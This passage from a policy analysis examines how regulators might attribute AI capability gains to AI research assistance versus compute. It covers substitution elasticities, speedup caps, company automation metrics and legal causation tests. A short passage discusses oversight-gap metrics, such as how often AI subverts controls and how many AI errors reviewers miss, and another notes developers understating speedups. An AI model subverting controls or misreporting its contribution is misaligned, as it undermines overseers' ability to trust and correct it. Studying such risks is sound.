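Others have used estimates from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI cited an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that complementarity this strong would soon stop any acceleration driven by software alone. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, with equal weights, fixed compute and σ = 0.7, unlimited research labour could make AI software improve at most about 6 times as fast as today. Economic estimates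 of σ in general imply ceilings between 2 and about 100 times today's pace.

Forethought thinks most of those ceilings are implausibly low. The economic estimates behind them come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but the argument extends them across many powers of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them cleverer. Another of Forethought's arguments applies directly to the second estimate from Whitfill and Wu. Frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anybody can run has fallen over ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not visibly slowed. That is fair evidence against a σ of zero, though purchased data may have kept the measured progress up. Forethought's own guess is a σ between about 0.83 and 1, based partly on conversations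 with AI researchers, and Forethought calls its note rough.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at AI companies, who imagined each employee replaced by 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast. They expected compute for experiments to be a constraint even with 900 times the research labour. This is weak evidence, because five people were guessing about a situation nobody has seen, but they do know how much compute their own experiments use.

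The choice of σ changes the division in the worked example, where AI multiplies research output by 4 and compute doubles:

| σ | Source of the value | Progress | AI added first | AI removed last | AI's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | 2.00 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | The illustration above | 2.67 | 36% | 80% | 58% |
| 0.83 | Low end of Forethought's guess | 2.79 | 51% | 78% | 64% |
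| 1 | The square-root formula | 2.83 | 55% | 77% | 66% |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, all research compute | 2.93 | 68% | 76% | 72% |

AI's contribution when it comes first ranges from zero to two-thirds of the gain. Its but-for share, shown in the "AI removed last" column, stays between 76% and 80% in every row except the extreme one. A regulator who does not know σ can therefore still estimate roughly how much of the gain would have disappeared without AI, at least when AI's push is the larger of the two.

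Tadepalli (2026) considers a different σ, which measures how well AI can replace human researchers across the tasks that make up research, and reports that no estimate of it exists. He borrows 0.61 from a model of economic growth and allows anything from 0 to 0.83. Tasks that only people can do limit research output, even when AI labour is unlimited. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling under his formula is 2 times the output of people alone when σ is 0 (Amdahl's law), about 6 times when it is 0.61 and 59 times when it is 0.83. In his simulations, learning σ exactly would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty over whether software improvements could keep accelerating by themselves. σ matters more for dividing credit, because it governs how much AI could have achieved alone. His model leaves out compute for experiments, so it cannot be used to settle the dispute about chips.

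Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. That result concerns the long run, but a regulator judging one year's gain has to account for whichever bottleneck applied that year. Better data would have to come from inside the companies. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, think both sides rely on shakier data than most people realise. One proposed experiment would randomly vary researchers and chips, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies AI labour instead of human labour.

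The trial of teams would give a first indication of σ. If the effects of the model and the chips multiplied, teams with both would have finished 10 × 1.3 × 1.2, or 15.6 projects. They finished 18, which would suggest that σ is below 1.

### What evidence can settle and what the rule must stipulate

Once the rule has specified everything else, there is a true answer to how much smaller the gain would have been without AI, even if nobody knows it exactly. There is also a true answer, but a different one, to how much AI would have added if compute had stayed the same. Whether a little more capability would speed up research enough to sustain further gains has a true answer too. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on Epoch's index takes about 15% more effective compute, so gains would sustain themselves without more staff or chips if each point made AI research at least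 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual effect since coding agents arrived is roughly 9%. That figure comes from engineers' reports of their own speedups, which can be badly wrong, but better trials could improve it, and estimating it doesn't require dividing credit among AI, people and compute.

When inputs are complementary, the percentage of a gain that AI caused depends on how the joint part is divided. The Shapley share is one convention for dividing it, and a good one when the shares must add up to 100%, as when splitting the cost of a levy. A threshold requires only a yes or a no, which the regulator can often give without choosing a convention. Suppose a statute applies when AI caused at least half the gain. With the square-root formula, AI's contribution is 55% if it is added first and 77% if it is added last, so the statute applies whichever method is used. With σ at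 0.5, the range is 36% to 80%, so the result depends on the method and the drafter has to name one.

The choice of method depends partly on the legal standard, but the but-for share has a practical advantage because it measures the gain that would be lost if a regulator ordered a developer to stop using AI in research. The developer would keep its staff and chips but lose both the part of the gain that AI produced alone and the joint part. The drawback is that the joint part would also disappear without the extra chips, so a developer can cross the threshold in a year when it added chips but its AI tools did not improve. The drafter can limit this by defining the counterfactual as the previous year's AI, which gives a developer whose tools have not improved a but-for share of zero.

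## Capping the research speedup instead of the capability gain

A rule can cap how much AI speeds up research instead of capping the capability gain. For example, a developer could use AI agents freely as long as its research ran no more than 1.5 times as fast as it would with the same staff and chips but without the agents, however good its next model turned out to be. The rule would need no separate test to divide a capability gain among AI, people and chips, because a speedup already compares work with AI to work without it.

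"Speedup" can refer to several quantities. Task uplift is how many times faster someone finishes a particular task with AI. Researcher productivity is how many times more of their intended work a researcher completes in a week with AI. The progress multiplier is how many times faster overall AI progress is with AI assistance than without it. At one company in one month, task uplift can be 10 while the progress multiplier is barely above 1. If a cap doesn't specify which quantity it limits, the same developer could be well under the limit or far over it, depending on which one someone measures.

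### From fourfold uplift to a progress multiplier

When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, it used its technical staff's productivity uplift to estimate a progress multiplier. The staff, probably the same people who answered the March poll, had put their uplift from the model at about 4 (the geometric mean of widely varying answers). Anthropic concluded that the progress multiplier was below 2, and that reaching 2 through higher productivity alone would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. Its reasons were that testing promising ideas at scale takes compute, and that each extra unit of research effort yields less than the one before.

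Anthropic did not publish the elasticity behind this estimate, which is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research output rises by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, though, the published figures imply a value for it. Write

M = Uᵉ

where M is the progress multiplier, U is the uplift in research output and e is the elasticity. If an uplift of 40 gives a multiplier of 2, then e = ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, and an uplift of 4 gives 4^0.19, or about 1.3. This is arithmetic on rounded figures, and Anthropic has not endorsed the result. It is fairly robust to the rounding, however. If "ten times larger" really meant anything from 5 to 20 times, the multiplier would lie between about 1.25 and 1.4.

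The researcher who used AI to make her plots had a task uplift of 10, but her productivity rose only about 1.3-fold. If all her colleagues had the same productivity gain, the progress multiplier would be 1.05, assuming an exponent of 0.19.

The exponent matters much more than the survey does:

| Exponent | Where the value comes from | Multiplier at an uplift of 4 | Uplift needed for a multiplier of 2 |
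|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | Implied by Anthropic's figures | 1.3 | 40 |
| 0.33 | Researchers' share of the cost of training models, about a third | 1.6 | 8 |
| 0.5 | The square-root formula, with compute fixed | 2.0 | 4 |
| 1 | Progress in proportion to research output | 4.0 | 2 |

With an exponent of 0.5, Anthropic's research would already have been running at twice its AI-free pace in March. If the staff had overestimated their uplift by a factor of 1.5, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did, the true uplift would be 2.7. The multiplier would then fall only from 1.3 to 1.2 with Anthropic's implied exponent, and from 2.0 to 1.6 with an exponent of 0.5. The choice of exponent therefore largely determines the result, and Anthropic has so far not explained its choice.

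A regulator could check the exponent against the developer's other decisions, such as hiring. An exponent of 0.19 implies that doubling the research staff would speed up progress by only about 14%. Anthropic says that doubling the rate of progress would take far more than twice the headcount, which is consistent with this. But a company that relies on such a low exponent should be able to explain why it keeps hiring researchers, even if the explanation is that a 14% gain is worth the salaries.

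The assumption of a constant elasticity is also doubtful. If chips are a hard bottleneck, each increase in uplift raises the multiplier by less than the last. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and fixed compute, an uplift of 4 gives a multiplier of 1.6, and the multiplier stays below 2 however large the uplift. Anthropic evidently expects a weaker bottleneck, since it thinks an uplift of 40 would be enough to reach 2. Also, once agents run projects with no researcher involved, output per researcher is no longer a useful measure of what AI contributes.

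The surveys need careful design and interpretation. METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February Risk Report, gave little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate the research before it could fully automate it. A cap on the speedup would cover that case, unlike a rule that applies only after full automation.

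*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a narrower multiplier. It covers only algorithmic progress, which the scenario takes to be about half of all AI progress, and leaves out growth in compute. In early 2026 the scenario's fictional leading company has a multiplier of 1.5, meaning that it makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. If progress from compute continues at the same rate as before, the overall multiplier is about 1.25. This is close to the 1.3 above mostly by luck, since the scenario's figure is a guess made a year ahead and the 1.3 rests on a poll. A statute that set a cap of 1.5 without saying which multiplier it meant could be read as allowing a 50% speedup in overall progress or only about 25%.

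Anthropic's August Risk Report still gave only an upper limit on the speedup. It described internal research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

### What the companies count

Developers publish other figures more readily, and a drafter might be tempted to cap one of those instead.

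In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's six-step scale, which runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

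To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Having Claude rate its own role is an obvious weakness, which a regulator could address by having people re-rate a random few hundred tasks.

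The index doesn't measure speed. Suppose the percentages are shares of working time, and that Claude makes the tasks it leads ten times as fast, makes the tasks it collaborates on twice as fast and doesn't affect the other 10%. Research would then run 1 / (0.26/10 + 0.64/2 + 0.10), or about 2.2 times as fast. If the speedups were 2 and 1.2 instead, the index would be the same but research would run only about 1.3 times as fast. The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change, because a modest improvement in the model could move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at once.

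By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), which also defines an agent-workday as eight hours. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as three days of research output for every human day, but it measures how long the agents ran, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. A cap on this ratio would have perverse effects, because a developer could move further from the limit by adopting a better assistant. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to about 1.6.

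The rest of OpenAI's data better shows where the agents fall short. In the past six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's supply of compute had also grown substantially, so AI assistance can't explain the whole increase. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures.

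Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics and expect none of them to track automation perfectly. The most useful one for a speedup cap is probably how researchers spend their time, because it can reveal a bottleneck. In the earlier example, code review went from a quarter of the job to four-fifths once AI had sped up writing code. A regulator who saw that shift in a company's time records would know that speeding up writing further could add very little.

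Chan and colleagues are equally concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much supervision AI research needs and how much it gets. They suggest tracking how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what permissions it has, how often it subverts controls and how many of its errors human reviewers miss. The last is the hardest to collect, because someone has to recheck old work. If the rule-maker's main fear is that people will lose track of the research, these metrics measure that danger more directly than any speedup does, since a company could supervise a twofold speedup well or a 1.2-fold one badly.

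All of this depends on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls such releases patchy and says the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research.

### Whether speedups compound

A cap at a fixed multiplier treats a developer with a constant speedup the same as one whose speedup keeps growing. Suppose AI makes research 1.5 times as fast at two developers this year. At the first, the multiplier stays at 1.5, so the developer does three years of research in two. At the second, each new model speeds up the work on the next, so the multiplier keeps rising without any more staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call the second pattern self-sustaining acceleration, and most of the worry about AI building AI is about that pattern.

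In their basic model, acceleration sustains itself if

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which the monthly amount of improvement changes when algorithmic efficiency is 1% higher, b is the percentage by which it rises when the model is 1% more capable, and c is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises 1%. The total, a + b × c, has to exceed 1 because a method that is twice as efficient needs twice as much improvement to double again. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, a alone is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find, so the feedback through AI, b × c, would have to be large enough to bring the total above 1.

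Their rough calibration puts the productivity gain at 9% per index point, below the 15% that the condition requires. With no new staff or chips, each point then takes about 5.5% longer than the one before, so after ten points the next one takes 1.7 times as long as the first. If each point raised productivity by 20% instead, the next one after ten points would take about two-thirds as long as the first. A developer with 9% gains can still speed up for years by buying chips, but not through AI assistance alone.

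The 9% is rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out crossing the line soon. Two of them, in METR (2026), single out the link from model capability to faster algorithmic progress as the most uncertain in the chain. They list several things that could keep an acceleration from lasting, such as shortages of data or compute, or AI that becomes excellent at optimising code without becoming better at other research, but they do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming.

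Favaro and Clark are more confident. They argue that even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, acceleration will compound, because each researcher will steer far more work while Claude does the rest. That argument supports a higher pace, but it doesn't show that the pace would keep rising by itself, which depends on whether each improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier. Their evidence on judgement is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had models suggest what to do next. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of them. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, models won only about 20% of the time.

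Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will limit AI self-improvement, because adding more agents and compute to a problem produces more repetition and waste. It therefore expects progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential in hindsight. Naam's finding that OpenAI's agents have improved more slowly on the company's real tasks than METR's chart would suggest fits this view, because self-improvement depends on gains in real research, and gains on tidy benchmark tasks do not contribute to it.

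Economic models can predict very different futures depending on their assumptions. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research, plus 5% automation in the rest of the economy, leads to infinite growth within six years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds infinite growth harder to reach than such models suggest, and describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Much depends on the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. The simulation starts from full automation, which Anthropic's index did not find in any part of the company's research, so it has little bearing on whether the speedups of 2026 compound.

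Ho and Whitfill state the condition in terms of the returns to research, r, where doubling the number of researchers multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ. If AI systems are the researchers, the loop is self-reinforcing when r is above 1.

A drafter who cares about compounding should therefore cap the growth of the speedup as well as its level. The randomized rollout described earlier measures this growth, since it compares each new model with the one before. The limit should apply per year, not per model. If each new model makes research 1.3 times as fast as its predecessor did, two models a year multiply the speedup by 1.7 and four multiply it by 2.9.

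### Where each cap is stronger

The main advantage of a speedup cap is earlier warning. In the earlier example, where AI's contribution tripled with every model, the fourth model is the first to exceed a threshold on the total gain, and the developer finds this out only after building it. A trial of the third model's effect on research could detect the speedup while staff were still using that model to build the fourth. The developer could then slow the research, for example by giving its AI agents fewer chips, whereas a developer that learns its finished model is too capable can only restrict that model.

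A speedup cap would also trigger in the lean year, when the progress multiplier is 2 but Anthropic's own clause would not trigger. Anthropic made a similar point in April, when it said it cared about the part of any acceleration that AI causes, not the company's total pace.

Capping the speedup makes attribution easier but doesn't eliminate the problem. In the imagined trial that varied both the model and the supply of chips, the newest model's uplift was 1.3 when chips were scarce and 1.5 when they were plentiful. A developer could therefore cross a cap of 1.4 by buying chips, without changing its AI. So the statute would have to specify the amount of compute per researcher at which to measure the speedup.

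The capability gain is easier to measure than the speedup. Outsiders with access to a model can run benchmarks on it, but measuring the speedup requires access to the company's staff, records and experiments. The progress multiplier is harder to measure than either, because nobody outside the company knows the exponent that relates research output to progress. Estimating it means observing how progress responded to research output in the past, which again requires separating the effects of AI from those of chips. A cap should therefore limit research output at a fixed level of staff and compute, which a trial can measure, and leave the progress multiplier as background.

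A developer could manipulate either the capability gain or the speedup, but it has much less to lose commercially by understating the speedup. Companies sell models partly on their benchmark scores, so making a model look weak can hurt sales. Staff who know that a high answer could trigger a restriction may lower their estimates of the speedup, and the company can choose a low exponent or count using last year's tools as working "without AI".

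Honest compliance with a speedup cap can also move compute into other work that advances capabilities. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, its compute for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, but its allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. A developer that switched off some of its agents to stay under a speedup cap could likewise use the freed chips for a bigger training run, and the next model might be just as large a jump. Only a limit on the gain itself, or on compute, would cover this case.

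A speedup cap also restrains safety research unless the drafter exempts it. Work that makes a model easier to control barely counts towards a limit on the capability gain, because it adds little to a capability index. An exemption is feasible, because companies can sort their research by purpose. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute and about 12% of the compute behind its AI-driven research. But an exemption would give developers a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety research, and some techniques belong to both categories.

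The capability gain is the better trigger for an order to stop training, because an outsider can verify it and it is closer to the harm. A speedup cap suits the earlier stage. If a trial found that the newest model raised research output more than, say, 1.5-fold, the developer would have to report the result and give an outside evaluator access before using that model to help develop its successor.

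## Choosing a legal standard of causation

A developer ordered to stop training will probably challenge the order in court and argue that chips, not AI, produced the capability gain. The statute therefore needs a legal test for causation, such as "AI caused at least half the gain." It also needs a standard of proof, such as "more likely than not," which sets how sure the decision-maker must be that the test is met.

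Courts have developed several tests for results with more than one cause. To see how they differ, take the developer from the square-root example, where AI multiplies research output by 4 while compute doubles. Its progress runs at 2.83 times the old pace, compared with 1.41 times without AI and 2 times without the extra chips. Whether AI caused "the jump" depends partly on where the statute draws the line:

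| Pace that counts as a jump | Without AI | Without the extra chips | What the jump needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the old pace | Still a jump | Still a jump | Either one |
| 2 times | No jump | Still a jump | AI |
| 2.5 times | No jump | No jump | Both |

### Whether it would have happened anyway

The usual test is but-for causation, under which something is a cause if the result would not have happened without it. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this test in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka died after a binge that included heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law set a 20-year minimum sentence if death "results from" the drug. Banka had also taken oxycodone and other drugs, and neither medical expert could say whether he would have lived without the heroin, though one thought his death would have been much less likely. The trial judge told the jury that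 the heroin only had to be a contributing cause. The Supreme Court disagreed and reversed the conviction on that count.

A but-for cause need not be the only cause. If somebody poisons a man weakened by several diseases, the poison is a but-for cause of his death as long as he would have lived without it. The Court also gave the example of a home run by the first batter in a baseball game, which causes the win if the game ends 1–0, but which nobody would say caused a 5–2 win.

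If the threshold is 2 or 2.5, AI caused the developer to cross it. At 2.5 the extra chips were also a but-for cause, but that is no defence, just as the victim's diseases would not excuse the poisoner. If the threshold is 1.3, the developer would have crossed it with the chips alone, so AI resembles the home run in the 5–2 game.

A statute's wording can determine which causation test applies. Unless the text indicates otherwise, American courts regularly read "results from", "because of" and "based on" as requiring but-for causation. They would probably read Google DeepMind's phrase "resulting in" the same way if Congress copied it. Congress could have written "contributes to" in the drug law, but the Supreme Court saw a problem with that wording too, because the government could not specify how large a contribution had to be. The Court asked whether 15% would be enough, or 5%.

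### When either cause was enough

But-for causation implies, oddly, that neither AI nor the chips caused the jump in the top row of the table, because either would have been enough without the other. The same problem arises in criminal law when two attackers act independently, one stabbing the victim fatally while the other shoots him in the head. Each could argue that the victim would have died anyway, yet courts generally hold both liable.

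In the 1980s the legal scholar Richard Wright developed a test that explains this result, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his "necessary element of a sufficient set" test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions, all actually present, that was enough to produce the outcome and would not have been enough without it. AI and the old chips together were enough to pass 1.3, and the old chips alone were not, so AI is a cause. The new chips are a cause for the same reason.

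This repairs the top row but makes the test too easy to satisfy for use in a threshold. Wright allowed part of a quantity to count as a member of the set. Suppose AI had raised research output by only 10%. Compute doubled, but a set could include just a 1.6-fold increase, which gives a pace of 1.26. Adding AI's 10% lifts the pace to 1.33, past the threshold, so AI counts as a cause even though the doubling of compute would have passed the threshold alone. The test was meant to stop wrongdoers from escaping liability by pointing to one another, and it cannot separate important AI assistance from trivial assistance.

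### Material contribution

British courts have a more forgiving test for injuries that build up from several sources. In *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956), a steel dresser had contracted a lung disease after breathing silica dust at work for eight years. Some of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and the employer was not at fault for it because no known method could contain it. The rest came from grinders whose dust extractors the employer had allowed to clog, in breach of safety regulations. The House of Lords upheld the worker's damages without requiring proof that he would have stayed healthy if he had breathed only the hammer dust.

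*Material Contribution* (Macpherson and Bergin) quotes Lord Reid's speech, which treats any contribution as material unless it is too small for the law to notice. In *McGhee v National Coal Board*, a later House of Lords case, one judge explained that the claimant does not have to prove that the employer's fault would have been enough by itself to cause the harm. Lawyers still disagree about whether this test is separate from the "but for" test. *'Material contribution' should be seen as an example of the 'but for'* (Foster, 2023) argues that it is not.

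By this standard, both AI and the chips clearly caused the jump in the example. AI would also be a cause of jumps in which it played a very small part. Zenith PI's *Material Contribution* (2016) describes *Carder v University of Exeter*, in which a man with asbestosis recovered damages from the university, an employer responsible for 2.3% of his exposure to asbestos. According to 12KBW's *Albert Carder v Secretary of State for Health* (2015), medical evidence indicated that this share made no discernible difference to his condition. In a year that brought two years' worth of progress, the five weeks' worth that Karpathy's agent found would be nearly 5% of the total, twice the university's share.

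A court can accept a threshold as low as material contribution because it can make the remedy proportionate. An employer responsible for 2.3% of the exposure pays for 2.3% of the damage, but a regulator cannot sensibly stop part of a training run. Material contribution would suit a levy that scales with AI's share, or a duty to report.

### When nobody can tell which cause it was

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at a quail in the direction of their companion, and pellets hit him in the eye and lip. Both had been careless, but nobody could establish whose gun had caused the eye injury. The Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof, making each hunter liable unless he could show that his shot had not caused the injury, because otherwise the injured man would have had no remedy.

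This doctrine would presume that AI caused the jump and require the developer to prove otherwise. The developer would fail if the threshold were 2, because without AI it would have reached only 1.41, but would succeed if the threshold were 1.3. The hunters' case fits the facts poorly, though, because only one gun could have fired the pellet that hit the eye, whereas AI and chips together produced the jump.

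*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), decided by the Supreme Court of California, involved a much larger group of possible defendants. Between 1941 and 1971, drug companies sold a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage, and it could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it. About 200 companies had made the drug, and Judith Sindell could not identify the one that had supplied her mother. Only five were left in the appeal, so quite possibly none of them had made the pills her mother took. The court held that each company should pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could show that it had not made those pills.

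Market-share liability works for DES because the pills were identical, so a company with 20% of sales had roughly a 20% chance of having supplied any given pill. Hours of AI work and hours of chip time are not interchangeable. If AI agents accounted for 10% of a developer's research budget, a market-share rule would assign them 10% of the jump, even if 77% of it would not have happened without them. The rule also does not determine whether AI caused the jump.

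### Apportioning the value of an invention

Patent law comes closest to dividing a gain among inputs, because a product may contain hundreds of inventions and the person suing may own only one. In *Garretson v. Clark* (1884), the owner of a patent on an improved mop head received only nominal damages because he had offered no evidence to separate the value of his improvement from that of the rest of the mop. The U.S. Supreme Court required patent owners either to make that separation or to show that the patented feature accounted for the product's entire market value.

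American courts still apply this rule, usually by estimating the royalty that the two sides would have agreed on. They accept approximate figures but want them tied to the facts. In *VirnetX v. Cisco* (2014), the federal appeals court that hears patent cases rejected an expert's use of a bargaining theory that started from an equal split of the profit. In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), it ordered a new trial on a $20 million award because the licences did not support the royalty rate an expert had drawn from them.

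For the developer in the example, apportionment would credit AI with between 55% and 77% of the gain, depending on how the expert treated the part that needed both AI and compute. The Shapley share divides that part equally between the two, much like the equal split the court rejected in *VirnetX*. A regulator who wanted to rely on the Shapley share would be safer if the statute named the formula.

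### A harm that has not happened

All these cases start with an injury or a loss, and the court works backwards to decide who is responsible. A threshold on AI-assisted gains classifies a research process before anyone has been harmed, which weakens the case for several of the doctrines. The courts in *Summers* and *Sindell* relaxed the rules so that innocent people would not go without compensation, but here there is nobody to compensate. The developer also owns both the AI agents and the chips, so there is no second defendant to share the blame, and neither using AI nor buying chips is wrong in itself.

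The finding also serves a different purpose. A court needs to know what caused a past result, while the regulator wants to know whether the next model will speed up research again. Even a correct finding about last year's research is only evidence about next year's. But the regulator can order a randomized trial while the research is under way, whereas the court in the hunters' case could not repeat the shooting.

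Merger law is a closer model. The US Clayton Act forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", so officials act on a forecast. Since the 1960s, courts have presumed that a merger creating a very large market share is unlawful, and the companies must produce evidence to rebut this. Customs rules that determine a product's country of origin also classify a process rather than a harm.

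### How sure the regulator must be

A civil court decides on the balance of probabilities, so a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which lawyers often put at 90% or higher, though courts avoid giving a number. Some American proceedings use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence.

Suppose the threshold is a pace of 2, the developer's observed pace is 2.83, and the regulator has to prove but-for causation. If the square-root formula holds, the pace without AI is 2.83 divided by the square root of the uplift in research output, so AI is a but-for cause of crossing the threshold when the uplift is above 2. Suppose an experiment estimates the uplift at 4, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to about 11. If we treat that interval as a statement of probability, the chance that the uplift exceeds 2 is about 92%.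 This comfortably meets the civil standard, but a criminal court might still acquit. With the same relative precision, the chance falls to 67% at an estimate of 2.5 and to 50% at an estimate of 2, where the party with the burden of proof loses even under the civil standard.

The formula adds uncertainty that the trial cannot measure. If research output affects progress as weakly as Anthropic's published figures imply, a fourfold uplift speeds up progress only 1.3-fold. The developer would then have reached about 2.2 without AI, and AI would not be a but-for cause of its passing 2.

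The civil standard treats a wrongful order and a missed acceleration as equally bad. In the forecasting example, a missed acceleration did twice as much harm as a needless halt, so a halt was worthwhile when the probability of acceleration was above 33%. A legislature that accepts those weights should set a standard lower than the civil one for temporary orders. An offence like the one in ControlAI's bill would need the criminal standard.

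In Anthropic's clause, "plausible" is a standard of proof and "substantially attributable" is a legal test. American federal courts use plausibility to decide whether a lawsuit may proceed, and there it means more than possible but less than probable. In *Bonnington*, Lord Reid refused to hold an employer liable merely because its breach could possibly have caused the disease. British law makes an exception for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. As the UK Supreme Court states the rule, anyone who wrongfully exposed the victim to a significant quantity of asbestos, and so materially increased the risk, is liable. A rule triggered by plausible causation is closer to that exception than to ordinary liability.

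"Substantially" is harder to interpret. In *Burrage*, the Supreme Court noted that a leading treatise had found no case in which an act was a substantial factor when the event would have happened without it, except where each of two causes was enough to produce the event. An American court might therefore take the word to require at least but-for causation. In the DES litigation, the Supreme Court of California required claimants to sue the makers of a "substantial" share of the drug, and later decided that 10% was too little. In the example, AI accounts for more than half the gain by either method of counting, so its share is substantial. At 20% the answer would be uncertain, so a drafter should replace the word with a number.

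### Who should carry the burden

The developer holds the staff records and compute logs, and only it can run a controlled trial. An outsider who has to prove what AI contributed will usually fail, and a developer that expects this has good reason to keep poor records. The California Supreme Court faced a similar imbalance in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient was injured while unconscious during surgery. The court required the doctors and nurses to explain what had happened, because they had access to the main evidence and he did not.

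There are two reasonable objections to putting the burden of proof on the developer. First, other courts have refused to shift the burden even onto proven wrongdoers. The English Court of Appeal had suggested that an employer who broke a safety rule must prove that the breach did not cause the injury, but in *Bonnington* Lord Reid called this a mistake. Second, the evidence will often be too weak to settle the question. If the developer always carried the burden, it would lose most of those cases, and the attribution test would add little to the size test.

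American employment law offers a compromise. Under *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), once an employee showed that discrimination was a motivating or substantial factor in a decision, the employer had to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. A statute on AI assistance could similarly require the regulator to show that the jump passed the size test and that AI did a substantial, numerically defined part of the research. The developer would then have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that its jump would have passed the size test without AI. A developer whose jump came from a much larger training run could use its compute records to show this. This arrangement suits civil orders, but for a criminal penalty the prosecution would have to prove causation.

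Anthropic's policy has moved in the opposite direction, since the company no longer has to show that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic commits to outside review only when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a model that the company itself has found to be over the threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. An outsider who suspects that the company has wrongly cleared a model has no burden of proof to meet, because the policy provides no way to challenge the decision.

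## Counting AI contributions that come from outside the developer

A developer that switched off all its AI agents would still benefit from other people's. Its researchers would read about methods those agents had found, its engineers would install free software that AI had partly written, and its training data would include text from other companies' models. A court can compare how much AI and chips contributed to a capability gain when the developer owns both. Outside AI help is harder to handle because the developer's accounts do not record it and an order to one company cannot remove it.

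According to Epoch AI, a company with few chips can keep up with richer rivals by improving its own algorithms and data faster than they do, copying their innovations, or using their models, for instance by training on text that those models generate. Copying and training on generated text both bring in other people's work, some of which may have been done with AI research assistance. Fortune reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days to find its 20 improvements. Somebody who copied those 20 changes into similar training code could get a speedup in an afternoon without using any AI.

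### What AI contributes to shared research

Most of the evidence on AI use in papers concerns their wording. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated AI use from shifts in word frequency across 1.1 million papers published up to September 2024. AI-modified text was most common, and grew fastest, in computer science. NeurIPS (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 996 submissions to its datasets and evaluations track from each of 2025 and 2026. The detector flagged at least half the text in 5.6% of the 2025 submissions and 43.7% of the 2026 submissions. No paper in a comparison set from 2022, before ChatGPT, had that much text flagged.

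These figures are a poor guide to how much AI contributed to the research. They measure AI-written text, so a researcher who has her own idea and lets a chatbot draft the paper will score high, while a team that writes its own paper will score zero even if its agent found the method.

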